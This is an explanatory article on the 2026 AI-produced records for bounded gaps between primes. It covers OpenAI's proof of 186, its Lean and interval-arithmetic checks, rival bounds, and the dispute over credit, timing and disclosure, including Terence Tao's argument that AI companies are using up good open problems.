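This inequality loses less as $C$ gets closer to $T$. The term $TC$ contains the product $AB_1$, whose moduli reach $x^{0.5253}$. The estimates for primes cover moduli only up to $x^{0.525}$, so they narrowly fail to cover this product.

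OpenAI replaces the primes in this term alone with a minorant from Stadlmann's 2023 paper. The minorant equals 1 at every prime and is negative only at certain products of five primes that are each at least $x^{0.19}$. Subtracting these products removes the part of the primes that is hardest to control, which leaves the minorant evenly distributed for moduli up to $x^{0.5253}$. It keeps at least 99.998% of the prime count.

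A minorant normally gives a lower bound because the other factor in the sum is a square. But $TC$ can be negative, and multiplying a negative number by something smaller can make the result larger. OpenAI therefore has to bound the error. Let $b$ be the difference between the prime indicator and the minorant, which is never negative. For any positive $\eta$,

$$2bTC\ge -\eta\,bT^2-\frac{1}{\eta}\,bC^2.$$

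Upper bounds for the totals of $bT^2$ and $bC^2$ are then enough. The total of $bC^2$ is the difference between an estimate for primes and one for the minorant, both covering the moduli up to $x^{0.502}$.

The total of $bT^2$ is harder to bound. The function $b$ is tiny on average, but $T^2$ might be large at exactly the products of five primes where $b$ is positive. OpenAI rules this out with a separate sieve that picks out two of the five primes and bounds how often the remaining factor has no small prime factors. With the best choice of $\eta$, the loss is small.

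OpenAI's proof keeps the primes themselves in the main terms and uses a minorant only in one correction, whereas the general theorem in Stadlmann's August preprint allows a minorant throughout the count.

With these parameters, the proof probably needs even the small increase from 0.2499 to 0.251, because the final inequality only barely holds.

### From 40 members to 186

Getting a bound of 186 from DHL[40,2] requires an admissible 40-tuple of diameter 186. OpenAI uses one that begins 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and ends 176, 180, 182, 186. All its members are even, none leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and none leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5. For each larger prime up to 37, the members also miss at least one remainder.

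The next table compares the supports behind the four records since 2014. The outer limit applies to the full sum and the inner limit to the smaller sum. OpenAI's figures leave out the minorant correction.

| Proof | $k$ | Outer limit | Inner limit | Largest modulus for primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath8b, 246 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | $x^{0.5}$ |
| Stadlmann, 240 | 49 | 0.2605 | 0.2455 | $x^{0.506}$ |
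| Axiom Math, 212 | 45 | 0.265 | 0.249 | $x^{0.514}$ |
| OpenAI, 186 | 40 | 0.2743 | 0.2499 | $x^{0.5242}$ |

The inner limits of the last two proofs are almost equal. An inner limit above 0.25 produces moduli larger than $x^{1/2}$ even when one multiplies the smaller sum by itself, so both limits are just below 0.25. OpenAI's main gain comes from the outer limit.

Going from 50 members to 40 lowers the ratio by 5% to 6%, according to the rough calculation used for the earlier proofs. OpenAI's support is about 5% larger than Polymath8b's, if one averages the outer and inner limits and includes the correction with the minorant. This comparison is too crude to show that the test succeeds, but it suggests that the larger support accounts for most of the improvement.

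### A margin of 0.002%

OpenAI still had to evaluate the integrals, which would be extremely difficult to do directly over the exact support because it depends on the prime factors of 40 divisors at once. The proof therefore starts with a simpler region that limits only the total size and the largest prime factor. On this region, the ratio exceeds the threshold by at least 0.0206%.

Some points of the simpler region violate the dense divisibility conditions. The proof sorts these points into six classes and bounds how much removing them can lower the ratio. An upper bound is enough, so a point may be counted in more than one class. The loss is at most 0.0183% of the threshold, or nearly nine tenths of the surplus.

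The remaining guaranteed margin is slightly more than 0.002%, or one part in 50,000. Axiom Math's margin was 0.11%, about fifty times as large. The true margin in OpenAI's proof may be larger than the guaranteed one, because the bounds on the loss are generous. An error of a few thousandths of a percent in the integrals could invalidate the proof, so the numerical check is essential.

### What is new in the proof

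Most of the number theory behind the proof was already available:

- Polymath8a had proved the estimates for singly and doubly densely divisible moduli.
- Stadlmann's 2023 paper contains the estimate that allows moduli up to $x^{0.525}$, and the minorant that goes slightly further. She proved the estimate for smooth moduli and indicated how to extend it to triply densely divisible ones. OpenAI worked out the details.
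- Baker and Irving had proved an estimate that OpenAI adapted for the minorant.
- Polymath8b had introduced the enlarged support and the step that drops a square.

Polymath8b had remarked in 2014 that its proof did not use the full strength of dense divisibility, and that doing so might enlarge the support. The obstacle was again that the integrals were hard to evaluate.

OpenAI contributed a way around this obstacle. Its conditions on $D$ and $E$ allow the larger support, and its bounds on the discarded points avoid the need for an exact integral. OpenAI also recovered part of the dropped square. The conditions look simple in hindsight, but nobody had published them in the twelve years since Polymath's remark.

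The proof uses almost all of the range in which primes are known to be evenly distributed, but does not extend it. The main terms go 0.0242 beyond 1/2, out of an available 0.025, so there is little to gain from larger moduli unless someone improves the distribution estimates.

OpenAI's proof relies heavily on Stadlmann's earlier work but not on her August preprint, which the paper mentions as independent, concurrent work. The paper also corrects some details in her published construction of the minorant, including the range of one variable, without changing the minorant itself.

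### What Lean checks and what the certificate checks

OpenAI published a Lean proof of DHL[40,2] that assumes the numerical bounds and two estimates for exponential sums. A separate program checks the numerical bounds, and the estimates are established theorems.

One of the estimates bounds a sum over all triples of non-zero remainders modulo a prime $p$ with a fixed non-zero product. For $p=101$, the sum has 10,000 terms, each a complex number of length 1, but the total has length at most 303. The other estimate bounds a sum of products of two similar sums. Both come from Pierre Deligne's work in the 1970s on the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, which is a different theorem from the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge proved in November 2026.

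The program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the calculation. Rounding can widen the limits, but the true value always stays between them. An accompanying document contains the coefficients, the algorithms and the records of the check, so others can repeat the calculation.

According to MathWorld, Lean's core program and Nanoda, a separate proof checker, both accepted the proof. A third tool, Comparator, confirmed that the theorem in the file matches the intended statement. Lean can show that a proof is valid, but not that its author has stated the right theorem.

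OpenAI's Lean file covers far more of the argument than Axiom's file for the bound of 212. Axiom assumed the estimates for primes, while OpenAI's file derives them from the two exponential-sum estimates.

### The bounds of 236 and 182

Several other people lowered the old bound in the same week. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Hanxin Zhang's proof of 240, dated 2 September. Kintali's bound of 236 is dated 1 September. He directed several AI systems, including Claude and ChatGPT, as they developed the proof. The coding system Codex wrote the programs, and Kintali checked them.

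Zhao Song and Song Yue (2026) gave a second proof of 236 in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236*. They submitted it on 4 September to a cryptography archive, which published it five days later. Their abstract presents the result as an improvement on Stadlmann's 240, but the bound was already out of date when they submitted it. The number 236 is the diameter of the shortest admissible 48-tuple, which has one member fewer than the tuple Stadlmann needed.

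As of early December 2026, the lowest bound appears to be 182. It comes from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript dated 4 September, one day after OpenAI's announcement. The manuscript's page names GPT-6 Astra as the author, "prompted by Romyar Sharifi", a number theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A bound of 182 leaves 91 even numbers as candidates for a gap that occurs infinitely often.

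A bound of 182 corresponds to DHL[39,2], because removing 186 from OpenAI's 40-tuple leaves 39 numbers that are still admissible and have diameter 182. By the same rough calculation, going from 40 members to 39 lowers the ratio by about 0.7%, while OpenAI's guaranteed margin was only 0.002%, so OpenAI's calculation could not simply carry over. A proof of 182 needs a larger support, a better function or sharper bounds somewhere in the argument.

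### The third company

On 3 September theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that Tao had mentioned a third company besides OpenAI and Axiom Math, but could not work out which one. It was probably Anthropic. 梦晨's article on the dispute credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.1 with a bound of 260, and some people who followed the announcements online also thought Anthropic had its own result.

The figure of 260 cannot be a record, since Polymath8b had proved a bound of 246 in 2014. It's also an unlikely result for this method, which normally gives the diameter of a shortest admissible tuple, because these diameters jump from 254 for 52 members to 264 for 53. The same article's mistaken figure of 220 for the bound of Charton and colleagues falls into a similar gap, between 216 and 226. The article is useful evidence of which company was involved, but not of what it had proved.

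## The dispute over timing, credit and disclosure

Critics accused OpenAI of copying Stadlmann's new proof, holding back its own result for a product launch, giving her no warning, and publicizing its models' successes but not their failures. The charge of copying is almost certainly wrong. The other charges have more merit, although some of the key facts are still private. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026), the main news account, described the episode as "another controversy" with OpenAI at its centre. It appeared three days after the company's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations set off a similar dispute.

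### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | OpenAI announces ten results found by an internal version of Astra |
| 22 August | A rumour circulates that an AI company has a much lower bound on prime gaps |
| 30 August | Date on OpenAI's paper proving 186 |
| 31 August | Stadlmann posts her proof of 240 |
| 3 September, morning | Axiom Math announces 212 |
| 3 September, later | OpenAI releases its proof of 186 and launches GPT-6 Astra |

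Axiom Math held the record for one to two hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to a participant on the discussion forum Hacker News. Tony Feng, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, publicly told the Axiom team that their world record claim might be out of date because OpenAI had just uploaded a proof of 186. Ken Ono called the day the craziest in the history of number theory. 新智元 quoted both remarks and introduced Ono as a professor at the University of Virginia, without mentioning that he co-wrote Axiom's paper.

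Outsiders cannot tell from the order of the announcements who first got below 246. Stadlmann had a first proof several months before she posted it, according to 梦晨, who cites Wikipedia. If the rumour was accurate, OpenAI had its result, or something close to it, by 22 August. No public document confirms either date.

Some coverage treated the time between releases as working time. 新智元 wrote that humans had needed twelve years to get from 246 to 240, and AI only three days to get from 240 to 186. But OpenAI's proof does not start from 240 or use the new theorems behind it. The three days apply only to Axiom's step from 240 to 212. Su, the OpenAI researcher, said he had watched the model lower the bound from 246 to 186. Su's account fits the mathematics better, though it leaves out the two bounds announced in between.

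### What mathematicians mean by priority and scooping

The first mathematician to prove a theorem has priority for it. The date of the first public version usually settles who was first, because private work is hard to verify. Two people who discover a result independently, without using each other's work, normally share the credit even if one publishes somewhat later. OpenAI follows this custom in its paper by naming both Maynard and Tao for their sieve.

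Scooping means publishing a result before someone else who is close to it. Often neither side knows about the other, and then it is bad luck rather than misconduct. Mathematicians object when the faster side knew about the other project and used that knowledge, by taking unpublished ideas or hurrying to finish first.

By these rules, nobody took a theorem from Stadlmann. She was the first to publish a bound below 246, and the bounds of 240, 212 and 186 are different theorems. But a proof of 186 also proves 240, so her bound of 240 was the record for only three days. Stadlmann had developed her general theorems to prove the next results that the same method would have given, but priority covers only what a mathematician has already proved.

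Tao credited Stadlmann with the method. His timeline of the problem appears in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of public statements from that period. For 31 August he listed Stadlmann's theorem on how primes are distributed and the bound of 240 she derived from it. For 3 and 4 September he wrote only that AI companies had raced to announce improvements on social media, without giving their bounds. That undersells OpenAI's proof, which contains a new idea about how two divisors can make up for each other's missing factors.

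### Did OpenAI copy the new proof?

OpenAI's proof takes its estimates from an older paper by Stadlmann and mentions her new one only as "independent concurrent work". The suspicion that OpenAI used the new paper is understandable, because it released its proof three days after she posted that paper, which also contains many such estimates. One participant on Hacker News thought the company had built directly on her new method, but others found both papers in the reference list.

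OpenAI's paper is dated one day before Stadlmann's preprint, but the company chose that date, so it is weak evidence of independence. The mathematics is much better evidence, because OpenAI's way of enlarging the support has no counterpart in her preprint and does not need the relaxed estimates that were her main advance. A proof copied from hers would probably have resembled Axiom's.

新智元 also described an abridged account of the model's reasoning, in which the model tried to prove the result for tuples of 41 members but kept getting a ratio of about 0.997, just short of the required 1. It then returned to the factorization conditions, split them unevenly between the two divisors, and succeeded with 40 members. This would be consistent with an independent search. But OpenAI prepared the account, and the file that 新智元 links to is named after the company's other paper, on long gaps. The account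 cannot show what the model had read.

OpenAI relied on Stadlmann's earlier work and cited her properly. Her name appears in the second sentence of the abstract, next to Polymath8a's, as a source of the estimates. Mathematicians normally use published theorems this way. The paper is unusual in having no human author, so readers have no named person to ask what the model had access to or when the work began. In explaining why he chose the problem, Su did not say when the work began.

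Mathematicians had already complained about credit in August, when OpenAI announced its ten results. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere packing result relied on a 2016 paper of his. "They are running roughshod over the work of others who came before them," he told *Scientific American*, as eChai Ventures reports. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge criticized how the company had promoted a result in group theory. OpenAI replied that it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice". In the prime gap paper, OpenAI cited from the start the earlier work that its proof depends on, so Miller's complaint does not apply to that paper.

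### Axiom Math's open use of her preprint

Axiom Math did build directly on Stadlmann's proof, and acknowledged it. Anyone may build on a public paper, and Stadlmann had told readers that greater resources could improve the bound.

In 2013, several mathematicians similarly rushed to announce improvements after Zhang's proof appeared. According to 梦晨, Tao recalled in September 2026 that the time pressure had led authors to cut corners in explaining and checking their work. On 4 June 2013, Tao proposed Polymath8 to turn the race into a collaboration, which Maynard later joined. No similar collaboration formed between the release of Stadlmann's preprint and the companies' announcements.

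A researcher can therefore be properly credited and still be scooped. Axiom cited Stadlmann thoroughly but made the next improvements before she did. OpenAI used nothing from her preprint, but its lower bound overshadowed both hers and Axiom's. Stricter citation rules would not have changed either outcome.

### Did OpenAI hold the result back for the launch?

theHigherGeometer's August post passing on the rumour included a guess that the company would release its bound together with a new model. Twelve days later, OpenAI released its bound alongside GPT-6 Astra. theHigherGeometer then wrote that the result had come "as rumoured", and a participant on Hacker News called the rumour "exactly true".

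A prediction this detailed is good evidence that someone with knowledge of the work had talked, and that OpenAI already had at least a strong preliminary result. It is not evidence of the company's motive. OpenAI still had to write the paper, produce the Lean proof and verify the integrals, and the margin was so thin that it could hardly have skipped verifying them. Twelve days would be a short delay for such work by the standards of mathematics, and only four days passed between the date on the paper and its release.

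OpenAI appears to have published the proof before it had finished its own checks. A participant on Hacker News quoted a note from the accompanying files, according to which there had been "no independent human semantic review", meaning that no outside mathematician had checked whether the Lean statements expressed what they were supposed to. According to the note, nobody had established a complete count of the places marked "sorry", Lean's word for a missing step, either. The independent proof checkers that MathWorld lists have since accepted the proof, so these gaps do not cast doubt on the theorem.

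The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had been waiting to publish in the week of the launch, and that competition from Axiom led it to publish slightly early. Another participant guessed much the same, noting that OpenAI seemed to have pushed "much harder and faster than planned" once the bound of 212 was out.

OpenAI does not always save its results for a launch. It announced the ten August results about five weeks before Astra came out. In May it had published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which an unreleased model had found during testing, according to the company's August statement on the website Human Progress. The announcements still publicized future products, and in August OpenAI described Astra as "our next major model". Because mathematical results from an unreleased model promote it whenever they are announced, the motive for choosing any particular date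 is hard to determine.

theHigherGeometer would have accepted a delay imposed by a journal, although mathematics journals seldom impose one, but objected to a delay meant to increase income or the share price. Mathematicians often keep results private for a while, and Stadlmann had done so for months, hoping to prove something stronger.

The more serious problem was that OpenAI's secret had partly leaked, so Stadlmann learned enough to make her hurry but not enough to plan. If the company had published in mid-August, she would have known that the bound was 186 and could have decided calmly whether to finish her own project. If nobody had talked, she could have kept working without the pressure, although the result would then have come as a shock.

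### Did the company know that someone was close?

In her preprint, Stadlmann mentions her lack of time but not OpenAI. Two small slips suggest haste but do not affect the argument. The main theorem has $H_m$ where it should have $H_1$, and at the start of the final section she says she will conclude the proof of the bound 246 instead of 240.

The accounts of why Stadlmann posted her preprint come from other people. According to 梦晨, Stadlmann was still working towards a stronger bound when she heard that OpenAI was about to announce a result on the same problem. She then uploaded what she had and admitted that she could not compete with a company's computing power. This account comes from Wikipedia by way of a news article that gets Axiom's bound wrong, so the details may not be exact. But Kowal independently names OpenAI's work as part of the reason, and the preprint fits this account well.

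The remark about computing power is also consistent with the mathematics, since running time and memory had limited Stadlmann's calculation. Maynard had praised her skill at computation, but she could not do alone in a few weeks what a computing cluster could do in three days.

OpenAI knew about her result before it released its own. The reference list in its paper, as quoted on Hacker News, gives her preprint's exact title, but with the word "Forthcoming" in place of a publication number. If the paper really dates from 30 August, the company knew her title and her bound before she had made them public. Alternatively, someone may have added the reference between 31 August and 3 September without looking up the number. It is still unknown when OpenAI first heard of her project and whether the news affected its own work.

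OpenAI could also have guessed much earlier that Stadlmann might be working on an improvement, since its proof relied on her older paper. That also made her an obvious expert to consult. Neither OpenAI's paper nor 梦晨's account mentions any attempt by the company to contact her.

OpenAI had a precedent for giving Stadlmann advance notice. One of the August results was a theorem on quantum games that continued work the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left off in 2016. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen says he received a write-up a couple of days before the announcement but was too busy to read it in time. A similar message to Stadlmann would have taken OpenAI almost no effort and might have led the two sides to publish on the same day.

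In OpenAI's defence, no custom obliges mathematicians with a finished, independent proof to wait for a rival or to warn one. Warning Stadlmann that a bound of 186 was coming might have put even more pressure on her. It could not have kept 240 the record for long, and Axiom could still have used her preprint whenever it appeared. But with notice, she could have chosen to publish 240 at once, to finish a stronger version of her own method for its own sake, or to compare methods with OpenAI. Comparing methods might also have produced a better theorem, since the two proofs enlarge the support in different ways.

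Contact between the two sides did not prevent a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI told him in two calls on 6 September that its model had found a proof by the same route. By his account, the company had started only after hearing of the pair's work, and it asked him twice to leave Alpöge off a paper because of Alpöge's employer. He added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

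Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. Scientific American reported that at a press briefing he denied the rumours about where the proof had come from and said the company's model had solved the related problem independently and by a different method.

The prime gap case is milder. 梦晨 does not claim that OpenAI took up the problem because Stadlmann was close to a result, and the two proofs follow different routes. Still, in both cases a competitor heard a rumour of the work before it was public. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that such rumours could now set off huge AI efforts and discourage mathematicians from sharing promising ideas (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

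### The ten results of August

The complaint about hidden failures began with the results of 1 August. The table lists them in OpenAI's order, and the last column marks the five that Alpöge solved again with Anthropic's model Claude Fable within 24 hours of taking them up.

| Subject | Result | Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal spheres can fill space in high dimensions | |
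| Codes | Much lower upper limits on the size of error-correcting codes | |
| Non-sofic groups | A group that finite permutations cannot approximate | |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproof: certain groups are not determined by the algebras of operators built from them | Yes |
| Arithmetic circuits | More steps are necessary to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, than was known | Yes |
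| Quantum games | The chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially | Yes |
| Closest vector problem | Even rough answers to a question about lattices, important in cryptography, are hard to compute | Yes |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of certain convex bodies, in every dimension | Yes |
| Ramsey numbers | A much larger lower bound for triangles in many colours, which resolves Erdős problem 183 | |
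| Extremal graph theory | Results that resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180 | |

OpenAI published proofs in Lean and a narration of the model's thinking for each result. It called the ten results "a selection" but did not say how many problems it had tried. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted the omission the same day and asked for the prompts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had tried "other major problems without success", including Millennium Prize problems, but gave no number. He added that it had not spent much on each.

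The only figure for that release is a rumour. On 2 September theHigherGeometer quoted a post from the blog Galois Representations, which reported talk in San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. That would be a success rate of 2%. The blog gave no other source. The true rate would be higher if OpenAI had other solutions that it did not announce, a possibility the word "selection" leaves open.

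### When failures matter

The number of failed attempts does not affect whether a proof is correct. In medicine, by contrast, a trial of a useless drug will sometimes succeed by chance, and unreported failures can make the drug look effective. If OpenAI's model had failed on 490 problems, the ten proofs and the bound of 186 would be just as valid.

The failures matter for judging the model's ability and the cost of its results. OpenAI estimated the computing cost at about $2,000, which Willison took to be a limit for each problem. On that reading, the ten solutions cost up to $20,000. If the company spent $2,000 on each of 500 problems, the total would be $1 million, or $100,000 per solution. That would still be cheap for a major theorem, but up to fifty times OpenAI's estimate.

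They also matter for comparisons between models. Alpöge gave Fable a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of the ten problems. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, seized on this and complained that OpenAI had not even had a control group. thezvi agreed that OpenAI should have given the same problems to its older model Sol with a similar budget, but he still found the results very impressive.

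But Fable's five out of ten is not comparable to Astra's ten out of 500, because Alpöge knew in advance that an AI system could solve each of his ten problems, while OpenAI had to find out which of the 500 could be solved. A fair test would give both models all 500 problems, but OpenAI has not published the list.

The same kind of information is missing for prime gaps. Su's account and the abridged reasoning do not show how many other problems OpenAI gave the model at the time, or how many attempts it needed for this one. theHigherGeometer remarked that a 2% success rate would be "a lot less shiny" than an announcement that a new model had simply looked at the problem and made a huge improvement. If the model had failed, the public would probably never have heard about the attempt.

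A list of failures would also help people in Stadlmann's position. Someone who has spent two years on a problem would like to know whether a company has already attempted it, and with how much computing. If the company tried hard and failed, that person has less reason to rush out an unfinished paper.

OpenAI disclosed more about the mathematics of its 186 proof than Stadlmann's preprint or Axiom's paper did about theirs. It did not disclose when the work started, what people contributed or how much it cost.

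OpenAI disclosed more about its success rate in October, when it published 722 papers at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried roughly 4,000 problems, by its own count, and arranged its results in 372 groups. That is a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which lowers the rate of complete solutions to about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

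These percentages depend heavily on which problems the company chose, so the rise from a rumoured 2% to 9% does not measure progress. Even in October, Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, and neither for the rest. They objected to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

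## Tao's argument that AI companies are using up good open problems

The complaints about timing and credit concerned the treatment of one researcher, but in the same week Terence Tao complained about the broader effect on mathematics. He argued that a good open problem is valuable mainly because work on it produces methods and trains people, and that a company cuts this work short when it publishes only the answer. AI now solves good problems faster than mathematicians can find new ones, so the supply is shrinking. And because even a rumour of progress can set off a race, researchers have a reason to stop sharing the ideas that lead to new problems.

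The prime gap episode supports much of Tao's argument, because the companies made most of the progress that existing theorems about primes allowed. But mathematicians can learn more from the new proofs than his pessimistic scenario suggests.

### What Tao wrote about each problem

Tao made this argument in a series of posts on the social network Mastodon, some about prime gaps and others about the Navier–Stokes equations, which he has also studied.

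| September 2026 | Subject | Tao's point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Navier–Stokes, then still open | An AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of new mathematics |
| 3 | Prime gaps | The companies' race was an "unedifying spectacle" |
| 5 | Prime gaps | A thought experiment about AI companies in 2005 |
| 8 | Open problems in general | Good problems are scarce, and rumours now set off races |
| 10 | Research in general | A quick solution can cost mathematicians the lessons along the way |

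The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can "blow up", for example by reaching an infinite speed in a finite time. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao (2026) wrote that an AI-generated solution might soon appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". People would then lose their reason to work on the problem before that work had produced new ideas. Tao used "contaminates" for Navier–Stokes, not for prime gaps.

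He added that an answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because users of fluid simulations already know from experience what these can and cannot do, and that the value lay in what mathematicians would learn while looking for it. Until recently, Tao had expected the problem to become one of the best examples of research with AI. On 8 September he described the usual approach, in which researchers use simulations or machine learning to find a candidate shape for a blowup and then try to prove that a real solution follows it. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had just published such a candidate for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. It looked stable in numerical tests, but there was no proof yet. Partial results like this give other people something to work on.

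Later that day, OpenAI announced a result, reached by a different route, about a fluid with an external force acting on it. Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result for the Euler equations the day before, as Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. Tao posted about scarcity and secrecy that evening, so he was responding to more than the race over prime gaps.

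### If AI companies had existed in 2005

Tao's thought experiment of 5 September is only about prime gaps. 梦晨 gives the fullest account. Tao imagined that AI companies as eager for benchmark results as today's had existed in 2005, when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım published their method. The table compares his alternative history with the real one.

| Year | What happened | Tao's alternative |
|---|---|---|
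| 2005 | The new method gives a finite bound only if one assumes the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture | Within a month, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing and push the bound into the low three digits. Progress stalls, and they move on to the next benchmark |
| After 2005 | Number theorists study the method and look for the missing step | Mathematicians regard the problem as saturated and leave. Nobody writes a proper paper about the AI proofs, and they never reach a classroom or textbook |
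| About 2010 | | One of the few people left extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output, but keeps it secret to avoid another race |
| 2012 | | This person fails to prove the twin prime conjecture, even with the latest AI, and gives up without publishing |
| 2013 | Zhang proves the first finite bound, Polymath8 improves it, and Maynard finds his sieve | Zhang is working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has chosen another field |
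| 2026 | Stadlmann proves 240 | "???" |

梦晨 also puts Zhang in the sandwich shop in the real 2013, which is misleading because he was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire by then.

The opening of Tao's story is plausible. The 2005 method only just failed to prove a finite bound, and Maynard's weights later succeeded without any new theorem about how primes are spread. A system with today's abilities might well have found those weights, and it would have needed them or something equally good to reach a three-digit bound. The companies' output in the story therefore contains the key idea, so someone can extract it in 2010. A readable explanation is missing, and so are people with a reason to look for one.

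Tao linked this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimize for it. A falling bound was a good sign of progress when mathematicians could lower it only by understanding primes better. A company that cares only about the number can lower it without passing on any understanding.

### How the race of 2013 became a collaboration

Human mathematicians also raced to improve Zhang's bound, and Tao now regards that rush as an early sign of benchmark culture. That race ended differently because he and others turned it into the Polymath8 collaboration.

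The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the format in January 2009, when he invited anyone with something to say about a problem to join in on his blog. According to Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, dozens of people wrote thousands of comments and, within months, proved a sharper theorem about patterns in coloured grids. They published it under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade.

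Tao had pointed out at the start that the format suits problems that break into simpler parts that people can work on at the same time. Zhang's proof was a good fit because the bound depended on how evenly primes are spread, how small a tuple this evenness allows and how narrow a tuple of that size can be. A participant could improve one of these and leave others to work out the effect on the bound.

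After two months of intense work, the group reached a bound of 4,680. Maynard then found a better approach and joined the second phase of the project instead of competing with it. That phase produced better numerical methods and the enlarged support, which Stadlmann and both companies reused in 2026. Tao praised Stadlmann's proof as an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath8b.

Polymath's weak point was that a moderator had to read everything, because anyone could contribute a mistake. Lean has since removed much of that work, as Hartnett describes. In November 2023 Tao invited volunteers to help put one of his new proofs into Lean. He split it into lemmas of about five lines, volunteers claimed the ones they wanted, and the computer checked the results. After two weeks the project was nearly complete.

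An open collaboration on Stadlmann's method would therefore have been easier to run in 2026 than Polymath8 was in 2013, but the companies left no time for one to form.

### What a problem is worth apart from its answer

Tao's argument depends on the answer being the less valuable part of a solved problem, a view many mathematicians share. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, because without it people cannot work out which answers they need. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue.

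Tao wrote on 10 September that mathematicians often play down the playful side of their work and present solved problems as its purpose. This did no harm while humans solved the problems, because they picked up insights, collaborators and new questions along the way, but an AI system can go straight to the solution.

Prime gaps fit this view well. Hardly anything else in mathematics depends on whether the bound is 240 or 186. Maynard's bound of 600 was the record for only a few months, but his sieve is now a standard tool taught in advanced courses. He soon used it to prove his theorem on the opposite problem, the largest gaps between primes. Number theorists would have gained very little in 2013 from learning only that 600 was a valid bound.

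Other answers are valuable in themselves. The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the standard estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ has an error of at most about $x^{1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows an error of about $x^\theta$, for some fixed $\theta$ below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that even this weaker statement has most of the consequences of the full hypothesis, and he called the implications "staggering".

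Mathematicians have long proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. They can now drop that assumption, even if they don't understand the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November. So the claim that an answer is worth little without understanding is right about numerical records, but not about a hypothesis that many other results depend on.

### What mathematicians have learned from AI proofs

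In Tao's alternative history, the companies publish nothing that people can learn from. The proofs of September 2026 were better than that.

Axiom Math's paper overtook Stadlmann's result, but it also spread her method and made it easier to extend. Anyone who improves the estimates can use the paper's computer search, which replaced her check by hand, to look for a larger support.

OpenAI's proof of 186 contains a reusable idea of its own, the conditions that let two divisors make up for each other's missing small primes. The idea does not depend on the number 40 or on any particular tuple, so it could be used in other sieves that need densely divisible moduli. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will build on it as they did on Maynard's sieve.

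The quasi-Riemann case is stronger evidence against Tao's scenario, because experts had analyzed the proof within two weeks of its release. The proof contained no new concepts, which surprised mathematicians who had expected the problem to require some. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The connections between those ideas are new, and people can now use those connections.

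But this case supports only limited conclusions. Radziwiłł and Dunn were unusually well prepared to read the proof because they had pioneered some of its techniques. Such experts exist because people spent years on problems of this kind before AI could solve them. Quanta also presents the proof as an exception among recent AI results, most of which nobody has analyzed in detail.

Mathematicians have also built on an AI proof in combinatorics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Nine mathematicians explained the result and simplified the proof in a companion paper. Within weeks others had improved the result substantially, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version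 of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

Less famous results get less attention. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao described this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. AI can produce proofs faster than people can check them, and much faster than people can absorb them. In First Proof, a public challenge for AI systems, participants submitted more plausible solutions than the experts and automated tools could easily handle.

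Poor writing makes the backlog worse. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem owes other mathematicians an explanation of what is new and what is not, and that OpenAI's October papers do not provide one. Calegari (2026) says in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that the same papers contain "tremendous ideas" but are "atrociously written". If both are right, mathematicians could lose good ideas much as Tao imagined, even though the proofs are public.

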